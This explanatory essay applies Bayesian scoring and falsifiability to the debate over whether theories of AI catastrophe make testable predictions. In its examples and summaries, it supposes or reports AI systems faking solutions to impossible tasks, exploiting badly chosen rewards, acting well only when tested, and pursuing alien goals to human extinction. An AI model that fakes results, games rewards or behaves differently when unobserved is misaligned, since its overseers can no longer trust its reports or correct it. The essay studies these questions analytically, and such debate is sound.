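# Honest Uncertainty and Empty Content in AI Risk Models

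## How a probabilistic forecast is scored by evidence

A risk model of artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of claims about how AI will develop and behave. Those claims may or may not imply probabilities for observable outcomes. Many risk models allow for the next AI system to deceive its testers, behave impeccably or do something in between. Critics see that openness as a sign of empty content, while defenders see it as honesty about how little anyone can foresee. The tools for judging between these views come from Bayesian probability theory, which describes how evidence should change a person's credence, or degree of belief, in a hypothesis, and from the statistics of forecast evaluation, much of which began in meteorology.

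Suppose developers are about to give a new AI system an impossible programming task, and it can admit failure, ask for help or fake a solution. Two forecasters, Ruth and Martin, both say that they do not know what it will do. Ruth has studied how earlier systems handled such tasks, and she gives a 50% probability to admitting failure, 25% to asking for help and 25% to faking a solution. Martin believes that AI systems are deceptive at heart, and he gives no probabilities. If the system fakes a solution, he will say that it has revealed its deceptiveness, and if it admits failure, he will say that it is winning its testers' trust. Both forecasters say they are uncertain, but only Ruth has made a forecast that can score badly. Someone convinced that AI is harmless could avoid being scored in the same way as Martin, by blaming a faked solution on a badly built test.

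### Likelihood and Bayes' rule

A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to an observation, fixed before the observation is made. If the system fakes a solution, the likelihood of Ruth's model is 1/4. That number means little until it is compared with a rival model's likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes the Bayesian view that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors.

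Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the effect. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a deception theory gives a 40% chance that the system will fake a solution, and an honesty theory gives 5%. A reader starts with a credence of one third in the deception theory, or odds of 1:2. The system then fakes a solution. The likelihood ratio is 40/5, or 8, so the odds become 8:2, or 4:1, and the reader's credence rises to four fifths. Evidence is often measured in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds, so this change takes 3 bits. The calculation appears in *Odds technical explanation*, a page on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

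### The log score and entropy

Grading a forecaster over many predictions requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns her stated probabilities and the actual results into a number. The obvious rule, paying her one dollar times the probability she gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a light that flashes red 60% of the time, blue 20% and green 20%. Under this rule, a forecaster who reports exactly those frequencies earns 44 cents a round on average, while one who claims to be certain of red earns 60 cents.

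Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she really believes, and only by doing so. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the logarithmic rule, which has this property, back at least to 1952. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. In bits, a probability of 1/8 scores −3. For the flashing light, the honest forecast of 60%, 20% and 20% has an expected log score of −1.37 bits. Exaggerating it to 80%, 10% and 10% lowers the expected score to −1.52, and claiming certainty of red brings a score of minus infinity the first time the light flashes blue. Scores are always zero or below, and closer to zero is better. (Much of the recent literature drops the minus sign and treats the score as a penalty, according to Waghmare and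 Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.)

Other strictly proper rules exist, and Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The reason to use the log score here is its tie to Bayes' rule. A forecaster who gives 60% to the first flash and then 25% to the second has given 15% to the pair, and her two log scores add up to the score for 15%. Her total over a whole record is therefore the logarithm of her likelihood for that record, and the difference between two models' totals is the number of bits by which the record shifts the odds between them. In the example of the faked solution, 40% scores −1.32 bits and 5% scores −4.32, which gives the same 3-bit difference as before.

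Even a perfect forecaster loses points when the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose Ruth's 50%, 25% and 25% are the true probabilities. Half the time she will score −1 and half the time −2, for an average of −1.5. Entropy is the average log loss, in bits, of someone who knows the true probabilities. Here it is 1.5 bits, and nobody can do better in the long run. Someone who gives one third to each result will lose 1.58 bits on average, of which 1.5 is entropy and 0.08 is error. We can calculate this split because we know the true probabilities, but an outsider looking at forecasts of a new AI system doesn't know them and sees only the total loss.

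### Calibration and sharpness

One partial remedy is to check stated probabilities against frequencies. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, defines a forecasting method as calibrated if events given probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. Of a hundred events that a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about seventy happen. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, so a forecast of a 95% chance of rain is sharper than one of 60%, whether or not it rains.

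Calibration alone is easy to achieve and does not guarantee a good score. *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* compares two people who answer ten yes-or-no questions. One knows nothing and gives 50% to every answer, which makes her perfectly calibrated. The other gives 90% to each answer he favours and gets two of the ten wrong, so he is overconfident. She assigns the ten correct answers a joint probability of 1/1024, for a score of −10 bits. He assigns them about 0.4%, for a better score of −7.9 bits. If he had given 80% each time, he would have been calibrated as well, and his score would have risen to −7.2 bits.

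Forecasts that look much more expert can also pass a calibration check while ignoring relevant information. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds of simplified weather. Each round had a random state of the atmosphere and an outcome scattered around that state. An ideal forecaster knew the state and centred her forecast on it. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, which had twice the variance of the ideal forecast. Both passed the standard calibration check, which looks at where outcomes fall within the forecast distributions. So did two other forecasters whose individual forecasts were distorted. Gneiting and his colleagues concluded that forecasts should be as sharp, or narrowly concentrated, as calibration allows. The log score takes account of both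 calibration and sharpness, and in this simulation the ideal forecaster beats the climatological one by an average of half a bit per forecast.

None of these checks works on a single forecast. If Ruth's system fakes a solution, her 25% is neither vindicated nor discredited.

### Falsifiability and twenty coin flips

Many people use a simpler test, falsifiability, which comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and Popper used this criterion to separate science from everything else. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. Popper also demanded that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*).

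Probability statements fit this scheme badly. A coin with a 50% chance of heads can land tails a thousand times in a row, and someone defending the 50% estimate can always say the run is a small part of a much longer, more even sequence. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, accepted that on strict logic no finite set of observations can falsify a probability estimate. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, point out that a forecast can be falsified only if it gives some event a probability of exactly zero. Under the log score, strict falsification is the extreme case in which a forecaster scores minus infinity. Ruth gave none of the three results a probability of zero, so no result can falsify her forecast in this sense. The same is true of nearly every forecast in medicine or meteorology.

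Popper knew that physicists do reject probability hypotheses, and he thought they could do so only by deciding to treat very improbable events as ruled out. Without this decision, he argued, anyone could explain the law of gravity as a fluke, because in a universe that lasts long enough, particles moving at random will eventually all happen to move as the law requires for a while. Olszewski and Sandroni find the idea of treating unlikely events as impossible in an 1843 work by the French mathematician Cournot.

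But a fixed threshold of improbability does not work. Suppose someone flips a coin twenty times and gets an irregular mixture of heads and tails. The fair-coin model gives each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences the same probability, about one in a million, for a log score of −20 bits. If a model were refuted whenever it gave the observed sequence a probability below one in a hundred thousand, every possible sequence would refute the fair-coin model.

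Nobody rejects the hypothesis that a coin is fair just because it gave a tiny likelihood to the exact sequence of flips observed. According to *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, a tiny likelihood counts against a model only if another model did better. If a friend had written down the exact sequence beforehand, assigned it a 99% probability and sealed the prediction in an envelope, one would suspect the coin, provided that she had sealed only one envelope and not a million.

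A rival hypothesis invented after the flips gets no such credit. Anyone can look at the sequence and propose that the coin was rigged to produce exactly that, a hypothesis with a likelihood of 1. But if there was a 1% chance before the flips that the coin was rigged to follow some sequence, that 1% had to cover all 1,048,576 possible sequences, so this particular hypothesis started at about one in a hundred million. The likelihood ratio of a million raises it back to 1%, leaving the overall probability of rigging unchanged. If the coin then repeats the same twenty results, the odds on rigging rise from 1:99 to more than 10,000:1, because this time the hypothesis was stated in advance. Popper reached a similar rule by a different route, proposing that scientists should never explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. In later footnotes, he treated the fit between a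 probability hypothesis and the data as a matter of degree, to be settled by statistics.

Twenty heads in a row would score −20 bits under the fair-coin model, the same as the irregular mixture. It looks like strong evidence against a fair coin only because people know about two-headed coins before the flipping starts. Even with a prior probability of one in ten thousand, a two-headed coin would then be favored by about 105 to 1.

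### Three things called vague

People call the fair-coin model, Ruth's forecast and Martin's theory "vague" for different reasons, and using the word in arguments about AI obscures what people disagree about.

A spread-out model has definite likelihoods distributed over many outcomes. Ruth's forecast is one. Its probabilities add up to 100%, and it can lose to a rival that put more on the actual result. That loss is the Occam penalty, the price in likelihood of having spread probability over results that did not occur. (Some theorists think that deep uncertainty should take the form of a whole set of distributions, a credal set, and object even to Ruth's exact percentages.)

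An uninformative model gives every outcome the same probability and never learns. At the start, it can be hard to distinguish from a model that spreads its probability widely but updates on evidence. Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten. One forecaster gives heads a 50% probability on every flip. Another starts by treating every possible degree of bend as equally likely and revises after each flip. Both give 50% on the first flip. After a hundred flips with ninety heads, the first has scored −100 bits and the second about −51. Someone who knew the bend from the outset would have scored about −47, so starting without that knowledge lowered the second forecaster's score by less than 4 bits. A steady 50% is the best forecast for a fair coin, so equal probabilities are a fault only when there is something to learn from the flips.

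A theory is elastic if its likelihoods are settled only after the result is known, so that any result seems to fit. Martin's theory is elastic, and if he claims that it made each of the three results 90% likely, whichever one occurs, his probabilities sum to 270%. A theory can be elastic from the start or become so later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought that psychoanalysis was compatible with all conceivable human behaviour from the beginning, while Marxism made real predictions and its followers added assumptions to rescue it when those predictions failed.

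In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky named a law of probability theory. A person's current credence must equal the average of her possible future credences, each weighted by the chance of the result that would produce it. If one result would raise her credence, another must therefore lower it, so a theory that counts every possible result as support breaks the law. Yudkowsky takes his example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote in 1631 about their accusers' reasoning. The accusers took an evil life as proof that a woman was a witch, and they took a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches take care to seem virtuous. Either inference might seem reasonable on its own, and an observer of a single trial would hear only one of them. Together they are incoherent, because if both kinds of life were evidence of witchcraft,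 the accusers should have raised their credence before learning how the woman had lived.

The law also fixes how large the opposing changes must be. The reader began with a credence of one third in the deception theory, which gives a faked solution a probability of 40%, while the honesty theory gives it 5%. She should therefore expect a faked solution with a probability of one sixth. That result would raise her credence in the deception theory to 80%. Any other result must lower it to 24%, since one sixth of 80% and five sixths of 24% add up to the 33% she started from. If Martin starts from the same credence and accepts these numbers before the test, an admission of failure will lower his credence by nine percentage points, and he can no longer count the admission in the theory's favour as a clever ruse.

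## The charge that AI risk models forbid nothing

Some critics think the best-known argument for AI catastrophe is like Martin's theory because no behaviour by an AI system could count against it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) gives the fullest version of this charge. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote it, co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they were partly answering claims that their own work will destroy the world. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for about two decades.

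### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training methods anything like today's will produce AI systems with preferences very unlike human ones, and that once those systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. In their book, they describe the preferences of a mature AI as "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

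Because this thesis concerns existing training methods, Barnett and colleagues expect evidence for it from existing systems. They ask for a theory of training that has already passed some tests, not for a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) as proof. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. The qualifier "functionally" is needed because a friendly superintelligence would refute the book's thesis, which makes the thesis falsifiable in Popper's sense. But nobody can run that test in advance, and if the thesis is right, nobody will survive to record the result.

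The book's main support is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet it produced people who love ice cream, which would have been hard to foresee. Barnett and colleagues answer that selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in her lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, directly adjusts every connection in the network, and they think it is more like learning in a brain. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. One critic, commenting on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2026, objected that developers make little use of this fine control, because they choose a simple measure of error and a simple rule for reducing it, both of which would easily fit into DNA. Whoever is right about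 evolution, Barnett and colleagues offer a rival theory. If behaviour follows training closely, trained systems should seldom surprise their developers.

Barnett and colleagues also note that millions of people use AI systems in situations that never came up in training. These users rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone, the behavior they say the theory "would most naturally predict". Yudkowsky and Soares discount this experience, arguing that developers repeatedly train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendly talk reveals little about what is going on inside. Many different goals could lead a system to act friendly, they say, and most of those goals would turn out badly if a much more powerful system pursued them.

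Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous, or may be planning to poison everyone. Many goals could lead a person to share food, but without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning theory is implausible.

The cookies have a likelihood ratio of about 1, because a poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring them. They therefore barely change the odds of poisoning, which were tiny to begin with because we know a great deal about coworkers. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI. Barnett and colleagues would still start with low odds of danger, while Yudkowsky and Soares would start with high odds because they think most goals compatible with friendly behaviour are dangerous. If friendly behaviour is equally likely on both views, it cannot show which starting odds are right.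 A million friendly conversations may add little to the first thousand if the same training explains all of them. Behaviour in new situations, with new tools, is more informative if each side says beforehand what it expects.

Yudkowsky and Soares also divide the future into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after. Engineers can test their methods only before, and the methods must then work on the first try after. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a long middle period. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut off but cannot take over the world, and they say AI systems will pass through a similar stage in which people can observe and correct problems. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. If the division is so sharp that success before it is no evidence of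 what happens after it, no number of earlier successes can lower anyone's confidence in disaster.

Finally, the critics turn to the argument's history. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about the dangers of AI long before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. According to Barnett and colleagues, they neither anticipated these models nor predicted that AI with such abilities would be easy to make friendly. When the models arrived, Yudkowsky and Soares maintained that their theories had been compatible with them all along. The critics conclude that the theory only explains data after the fact, and they compare this way of arguing to theology. They write that belief in a flat Earth, though false, does not deserve that label because it at least starts from observations.

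### Barnett's demand for earlier predictions

Barnett had made a related point in May 2024, in a public reply to MIRI (2024), which explained MIRI's communications strategy after its turn from technical research towards policy. He noted that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development, while his own estimate was below 20%. He argued that a model that can support such high confidence should also yield novel predictions about the world before the catastrophe, so that other people can test it. He knew of no major prediction of this kind from MIRI that had been confirmed in twenty years, and he rejected Yudkowsky's answer that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them.

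The demand is reasonable as a default. An astronomer who is sure an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually tell her colleagues where to look for it before then. If she could not, they would want to know why she was sure.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who thinks an outcome about as bad as extinction is more likely than not, asked Barnett whether this complaint applied to him. Barnett said it did not, because Kokotajlo had published detailed predictions about the next several years. Someone can therefore think catastrophe is likely and still make testable claims, so critics need to support the charge against particular people and texts.

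### Two complaints with different evidence

People who call a theory unfalsifiable may mean that its supporters never made a distinctive prediction, or that they made one, saw it fail and reinterpreted it. Barnett and colleagues mention both possibilities and write that "the result is the same". The log score treats them differently. Suppose a theory assigned friendly chatbots a probability of 20% and its rival assigned them 80%. When friendly chatbots appear, the theory scores 2 bits worse than its rival, and supporters who later claim that it had assigned 80% all along are hiding that loss. If the theory never implied any probability for friendly chatbots, it loses nothing, but its supporters can't count any other result of that kind in its favor either.

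The two complaints also need different evidence. To show that a prediction failed and was then explained away, a critic needs an earlier text implying that some result was unlikely, evidence that the result occurred, and a later text denying the conflict. A critic who says supporters never made a distinctive prediction has to search their writings and find none. A defender can answer with a single example, if it is dated before the result and gave that result a clearly higher probability than rivals did at the time.

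The critics sometimes object both that a claim predicts nothing and that the evidence counts against it, but these objections can't both be right. If the theory "most naturally" predicts that AI systems will plot to kill people, then it does predict something, and the absence of plots is evidence against it. The good behaviour of current systems is not evidence against the theory if it predicts nothing about them.

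Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have published a reply to the essay. The longest reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, is by a LessWrong user who signs as S.K. and denies that the theory predicts plots today. S.K. points out that no existing system could survive without people or take over the world, so a system with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. That is a fair reading of the theory, and it makes the absence of plots about equally likely whether the theory is true or false. But S.K. adds that the most advanced systems probably know when they are being tested. A defender who attributes good behaviour in tests to this awareness, and bad behaviour to alien goals, is reasoning as Martin does. To avoid this, S.K. would have to say in advance how a system's behaviour should change when it believes that nobody is watching or that it could succeed.

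### Whether anyone made a distinctive prediction

Some people close to MIRI think there is already enough evidence to answer Barnett. Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, writes that MIRI's core predictions about how machines would misbehave at current levels "are being borne out". He lists emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies, which are measures of success that stop tracking what people want once a system optimises for them.

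At least one item on this list was common knowledge before MIRI existed. Another commenter under Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum points to a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for moving towards the target but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it kept collecting rewards by circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a track learned to shuttle back and forth along one straight stretch. Anyone who knew this literature could have predicted that later systems would exploit badly chosen rewards. Such a prediction can be correct without supporting a theory of doom over a more hopeful one from someone who had read the same papers. Predictions about deception and emergent drives may provide better support,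 but Sabien's remark does not include the dates and probabilities that would show it.

Predictions of what AI could do some day raise a different difficulty, because an early failure does not refute them. Martin Randall, who took part in the discussion after Barnett's 2024 reply, went back to MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and drew out its implied predictions, including that an AI can earn money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Randall thought that these had aged very well, but he noted that nothing could have refuted them at the time. If one system lacked charisma, a later one might still have it.

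Kokotajlo gives a more favourable account of the record, using a cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. Someone who warns that the fire will kill the dog also predicts that the room will get hotter and brighter. That prediction is risky if other people expect the fire to go out, but it doesn't distinguish the warner's view from that of someone who agrees that the fire will grow but thinks the dog will somehow be fine. He argues that people who feared AI likewise made risky predictions compared with the many who thought that human-level AI was impossible in their lifetimes, or that it would remain a passive tool. But in his account, they made none that would distinguish their view from that of optimists who also expected powerful AI agents.

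This answers part of Barnett's complaint, since the worriers did predict how far AI would advance. But the arrival of powerful AI cannot favor the claim that it will kill everyone over the view of someone like the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who also forecast human-level AI but welcomed it. The disputed part of the theory is about what AI systems will want, which a forecast of their abilities does not test.

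### Is falsifiability a relation between two theories?

Kokotajlo concludes from such cases that, strictly speaking, nobody should call a theory unfalsifiable on its own. The term is shorthand for saying that two theories make the same predictions, at least until some date, in which case they are equally untestable. If theories of doom and theories of safety make the same predictions about everything before superintelligence, an optimist has no more right than a pessimist to complain that the other side's theory is unfalsifiable. The optimist should say instead that he prefers his own theory on other grounds and does not expect evidence to change his mind in time.

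Randall illustrated his objection with three theories about the colour of the sky. One implies that the sky is green, another that it is not green, and a third that it could be either. A look at the sky can refute the first or the second, but never the third. In his second example, Jesus returning tomorrow would refute the claim that he will never return, but a day without his return would refute neither that claim nor the claim that he eventually will.

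Kokotajlo replied that an uneventful day does count a little against the prophecy. If a believer gives the return a one-in-a-thousand chance each day, every quiet day provides about 0.0014 bits of evidence against her belief, compared with the belief that it will never happen. After a thousand quiet days, the odds on her belief have fallen by a factor of about 2.7. Randall was using falsifiability in the usual sense of logical contradiction, and Kokotajlo pointed out that by this standard even the leading theories of cosmology would be unfalsifiable, because they give almost any experience at least a tiny probability.

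The arithmetic supports each of them on a different point. When an observation shifts the odds between two theories, one gains as many bits as the other loses, but one theory can risk a larger loss than the other. Suppose the green theory gives green a 95% chance and its rival gives it 50%. If the sky is green, the green theory gains 0.9 bits on its rival, and if the sky is any other colour, it loses 3.3. Its possible loss is much larger than its possible gain, which is what Randall meant when he called some hypotheses more vulnerable to evidence than others.

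Kokotajlo's symmetry also assumes that both theories have likelihoods. If "could be either" comes with no probabilities, there is nothing to compare, and the rival theory does not share the defect. His argument therefore defends a pessimist who expects the same near-term behaviour as an optimist, but only if the pessimist is willing to give probabilities. His point about quiet days also does not carry over directly to AI. The book's thesis is conditional on superintelligence, so years without a catastrophe are not evidence against it until someone builds one.

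Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, provide some evidence that optimists and pessimists see the present in much the same way. They used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, which yielded 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and causal claims, and rarely from current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed on the state of the technology but disagreed on how fast it would advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

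These results fit Kokotajlo's picture but do not establish it. People can agree on a fact today even if only one of them predicted it, and the study measures what guests said in conversation without assigning probabilities to their statements. LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement about speed is also testable well before any catastrophe.

Kokotajlo accepts that talk of falsifiability is useful for judging people. Fortune-tellers and pundits avoid predictions that differ from what their audience already expects, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. By this standard, he rates MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who worry about AI, and he thinks that he and Barnett both have more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. Another critic complained that an attempt to agree on a bet with Soares failed, and that a similar attempt with Yudkowsky produced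 little more than a bet on when AI would solve an International Mathematical Olympiad challenge. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, quoted and disputed this complaint.

None of this makes the book's thesis false. If nobody can test the claim that superintelligence will kill everyone, nobody can test its denial either, and untestability cannot count against both. There may be an innocent reason for the lack of tests. One person who replied to Barnett in 2024 argued that any simulated world simple enough for a safe experiment is too simple to show the danger. Such a world may contain no people to harm, or it may allow a programmer to list and forbid every harmful action. He concluded that the absence of tests should neither lower nor raise anyone's credence in catastrophe.

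A narrower version of Barnett's complaint about missing predictions still holds after these replies. The thesis does forbid something, since it rules out a friendly superintelligence. But its defenders have not pointed to a dated prediction about the motives of earlier systems that a well-informed optimist would have thought unlikely. Until they do, confidence above 80% has to rest on the theoretical arguments rather than on how AI systems have behaved so far.

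### Confidence that rises must be able to fall

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher and critic of MIRI, thinks its defenders concede too much when they say their theory makes no predictions before the end. His argument applies the conservation of expected evidence. People at MIRI seem to have grown more confident over the years. If observations caused this, those observations must have been more likely under their theory than under its rivals. Some other possible observations would then have lowered their confidence, so the theory was testable all along.

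In the book, for example, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehaviour and write that these look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. They can count the misbehaviour in the theory's favour only if they would have counted its absence against the theory. They would be more convincing if they had said so before the systems misbehaved.

Turner's argument can be answered, because a person can become more confident without observing anything new about AI. A mathematician who proves a theorem, for example, changes her mind through reasoning alone. One of MIRI's sympathisers said he had grown more confident mostly by watching other people keep defending their hopes for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with arguments he thought invalid. He also derived predictions from this, including that the field would continue to lack a clear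 theory of alignment. This is a legitimate answer, and that prediction could be refuted. But it is a prediction about researchers, and an optimist who expects trial and error to work without a clear theory could easily agree with it.

Turner's rule also applies to the optimists. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett took the apparently ethical behaviour of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as significant evidence that alignment generalises well, though he did not think it proved that smarter systems would be easy to align. Since he counts good behaviour in favour of his view, he also has to count some bad behaviour against it. Yet Barnett and colleagues call the six kinds of misbehaviour distinctly human and write that a theory of "human drives" explains them better than a theory of alien ones. Human conduct ranges from very good to very bad, so human drives can accommodate almost any result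 unless someone states beforehand how often each kind of conduct should appear. Without such a statement, the theory deserves no more credit than one made to fit the results after they were known.

### Whether failed predictions were reinterpreted

Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares have consistently declared new evidence compatible with their old views, but do not quote any earlier prediction alongside a later denial of it. Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee friendly chatbots, but this does not show that they predicted unfriendly ones.

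Barnett had made a more careful case in an earlier essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and respect moral limits fairly well, and people were asking whether Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now think alignment easier than they had. Citing a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, Barnett argued that MIRI had described specifying human values, in a form that a machine could be told to pursue, as a hard problem in its own right. He stressed that he was not accusing MIRI of having thought that AI would fail to understand those values. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person and would report its judgments openly when asked, so Barnett thought that a large part of the specification problem had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected.

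Soares replied that he could barely see how GPT-4 contradicted anything he had said, unless he had claimed that getting an AI to understand ethics would be hard. Both men agreed that he had not. In his view, knowing what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre was never the hard part of specifying values. Barnett asked why, in that case, Yudkowsky and Soares had told the story of Mickey Mouse, who commands a magic broom to fill a cauldron and gets a flood that a broom with ordinary human judgment would have prevented by stopping in time.

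Much of this dispute depends on what "human values" meant in the older texts. The term might have meant what people say when asked about right and wrong, which GPT-4 can supply, or what they would want after long and idealised reflection, which GPT-4 has not been shown to supply. If MIRI always meant the second, it has nothing to retract. If the older texts switched between the two meanings, a reader in 2016 could reasonably have expected a machine like GPT-4 to be much harder to build.

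One reader who accepted Barnett's account still thought the damage was small. He counted 43 items in Yudkowsky's published list of reasons for pessimism and judged that GPT-4 was relevant to about half of one. That may be right, but a theory with dozens of separate routes to disaster, each supposedly sufficient, will survive almost any single result. Its defenders should be able to name a result that would rule out many of these routes at once.

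Barnett's documents show that the older warnings could be read in a way that made GPT-4 a surprise. They do not show that Yudkowsky or Soares changed their position and hid the change, so the accusation of reinterpretation remains unproven. Settling it would require knowing what probability they gave in 2016 to a machine with GPT-4's moral judgment and openness arriving by 2023, and there seems to be no record of one.

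## The Bayesian reply that spreading probability carries its own price

Some Bayesians think nobody needs a special rule against unfalsifiable theories, because the probabilities a theory assigns to all possible results must sum to one. A theory that allows more results must give each one less probability on average, so it tends to gain less support when one of them occurs. This reduction is called the Occam penalty.

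On this view, a ban on unfalsifiable theories would also rule out good ones. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) describes how compilers of mathematical tables used to catch plagiarists. Suppose a compiler calculates 1,000 sines to five decimal places and rounds them to four. About 100 of them end in a 5, and he rounds these up or down at random, which doesn't harm the table. A competitor then publishes her own table. The hypothesis that she worked independently is compatible with every pattern of rounding, so no pattern can falsify it, and for most honest tables it is true. But it spreads its probability over 2^100 patterns. If her pattern matches his exactly, the match favors the hypothesis that she copied him by 100 bits, a factor of about 10^30.

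### A number from 0 to 99

*Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* works through a smaller case. Its author is Yudkowsky, whose own theory of AI now faces the charge of forbidding nothing. A shopper visits the supermarket every Wednesday and writes down the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts, which gives her a number from 0 to 99. She considers three theories:

- The precise theory gives a 90% probability to 51 and divides the other 10% among the remaining 99 numbers, at about 0.1% each.
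- The vague theory gives a 90% probability to the fifties as a whole, or 9% to each number from 50 to 59.
- The ignorant theory gives 1% to every number.

The first price ends in 51. The precise theory gave 90% to 51 itself, while the vague theory gave 90% to the fifties as a whole and only 9% to 51, so the result favors the precise theory by 10 to 1. Someone defending the vague theory can't claim 90% for each number in the fifties, just as Martin couldn't for each of his three results. The result still favors the vague theory over the ignorant one by 9 to 1.

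Now suppose that the first three prices had ended in 52, 51 and 58.

| Theory | Probability of 51 | Probability of 52, 51, 58 | Log score for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 90% | 0.92 in a million | −20.1 bits |
| Vague | 9% | 729 in a million | −10.4 bits |
| Ignorant | 1% | 1 in a million | −19.9 bits |

This time the vague theory beats the precise one by roughly 800 to 1. The precise theory does slightly worse than even the ignorant one, because it assigned so little probability to 52 and 58.

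Yudkowsky concludes that precision and vagueness are properties of theories, while the price itself either stays constant or varies. If it varies within the fifties, the spread-out theory describes it correctly, and a sharper theory will do better only if it can predict the changes. The same holds for Ruth's forecast. If similar AI systems respond differently to the same impossible task, and nobody can tell in advance how a given system will respond, then 50%, 25% and 25% may be the best forecast available. If every system turns out to fake a solution, she will score much worse than anyone who predicted that.

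### Why the starting odds matter

As with the rigged coin, the prior odds remove the advantage of proposing the sharpest theory after seeing the result. For the walnuts, Yudkowsky supposes a 50% chance that the last two digits of the price can be anything, a 25% chance that they stay within one block of ten, such as the fifties or the sixties, and a 25% chance that they are always the same. There are ten blocks and a hundred numbers, so each block starts with 2.5% and each number with 0.25%. The odds on "always 51", "in the fifties" and "anything" are therefore 1:10:200.

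After one price ending in 51, the shopper multiplies these odds by 90, 9 and 1, which gives 90:90:200. "Always 51" is now only as likely as "in the fifties". The shopper has learned which constant price and which block remain plausible, but nothing about whether the price is constant. The probability that it is constant is still 25%, because the hundred constant-price theories, averaged together, gave 51 the same 1% as everything else. A second 51 changes the odds to 810:81:20 and raises the probability of "always 51" to 89%.

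If the three prices are 52, 51 and 58 instead, the probability of "in the fifties" rises to about 97%, and that of "always 51" falls to about one in 8,000. So the starting odds matter most when there is little evidence, and a few more results can outweigh them.

Prior odds are also a reason to qualify the demand for bold predictions about AI. A very specific forecast gains more support than a broad one if it comes true, but it should start with a lower probability.

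These percentages compare only the theories someone has thought to include. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, warns that a model with a probability near 100% may only be less useless than the others on the list. If the price of walnuts were rising by a few cents a month, none of the shopper's three theories would reveal it.

### Imprecise theories can win

Yudkowsky does not think a theory has to make exact predictions to deserve belief. In the nineteenth century, Darwin's theory of evolution made no quantitative predictions and mostly explained what people had already seen. It did imply that the Earth was very old, probably hundreds of millions of years or more. The physicist Lord Kelvin objected that the Sun could not have burned for that long, because by the best calculations of the time, gravitational energy could have kept it going for only about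 40 million years. Kelvin had the more precise theory, but he did not know about nuclear reactions, and the biologists were right.

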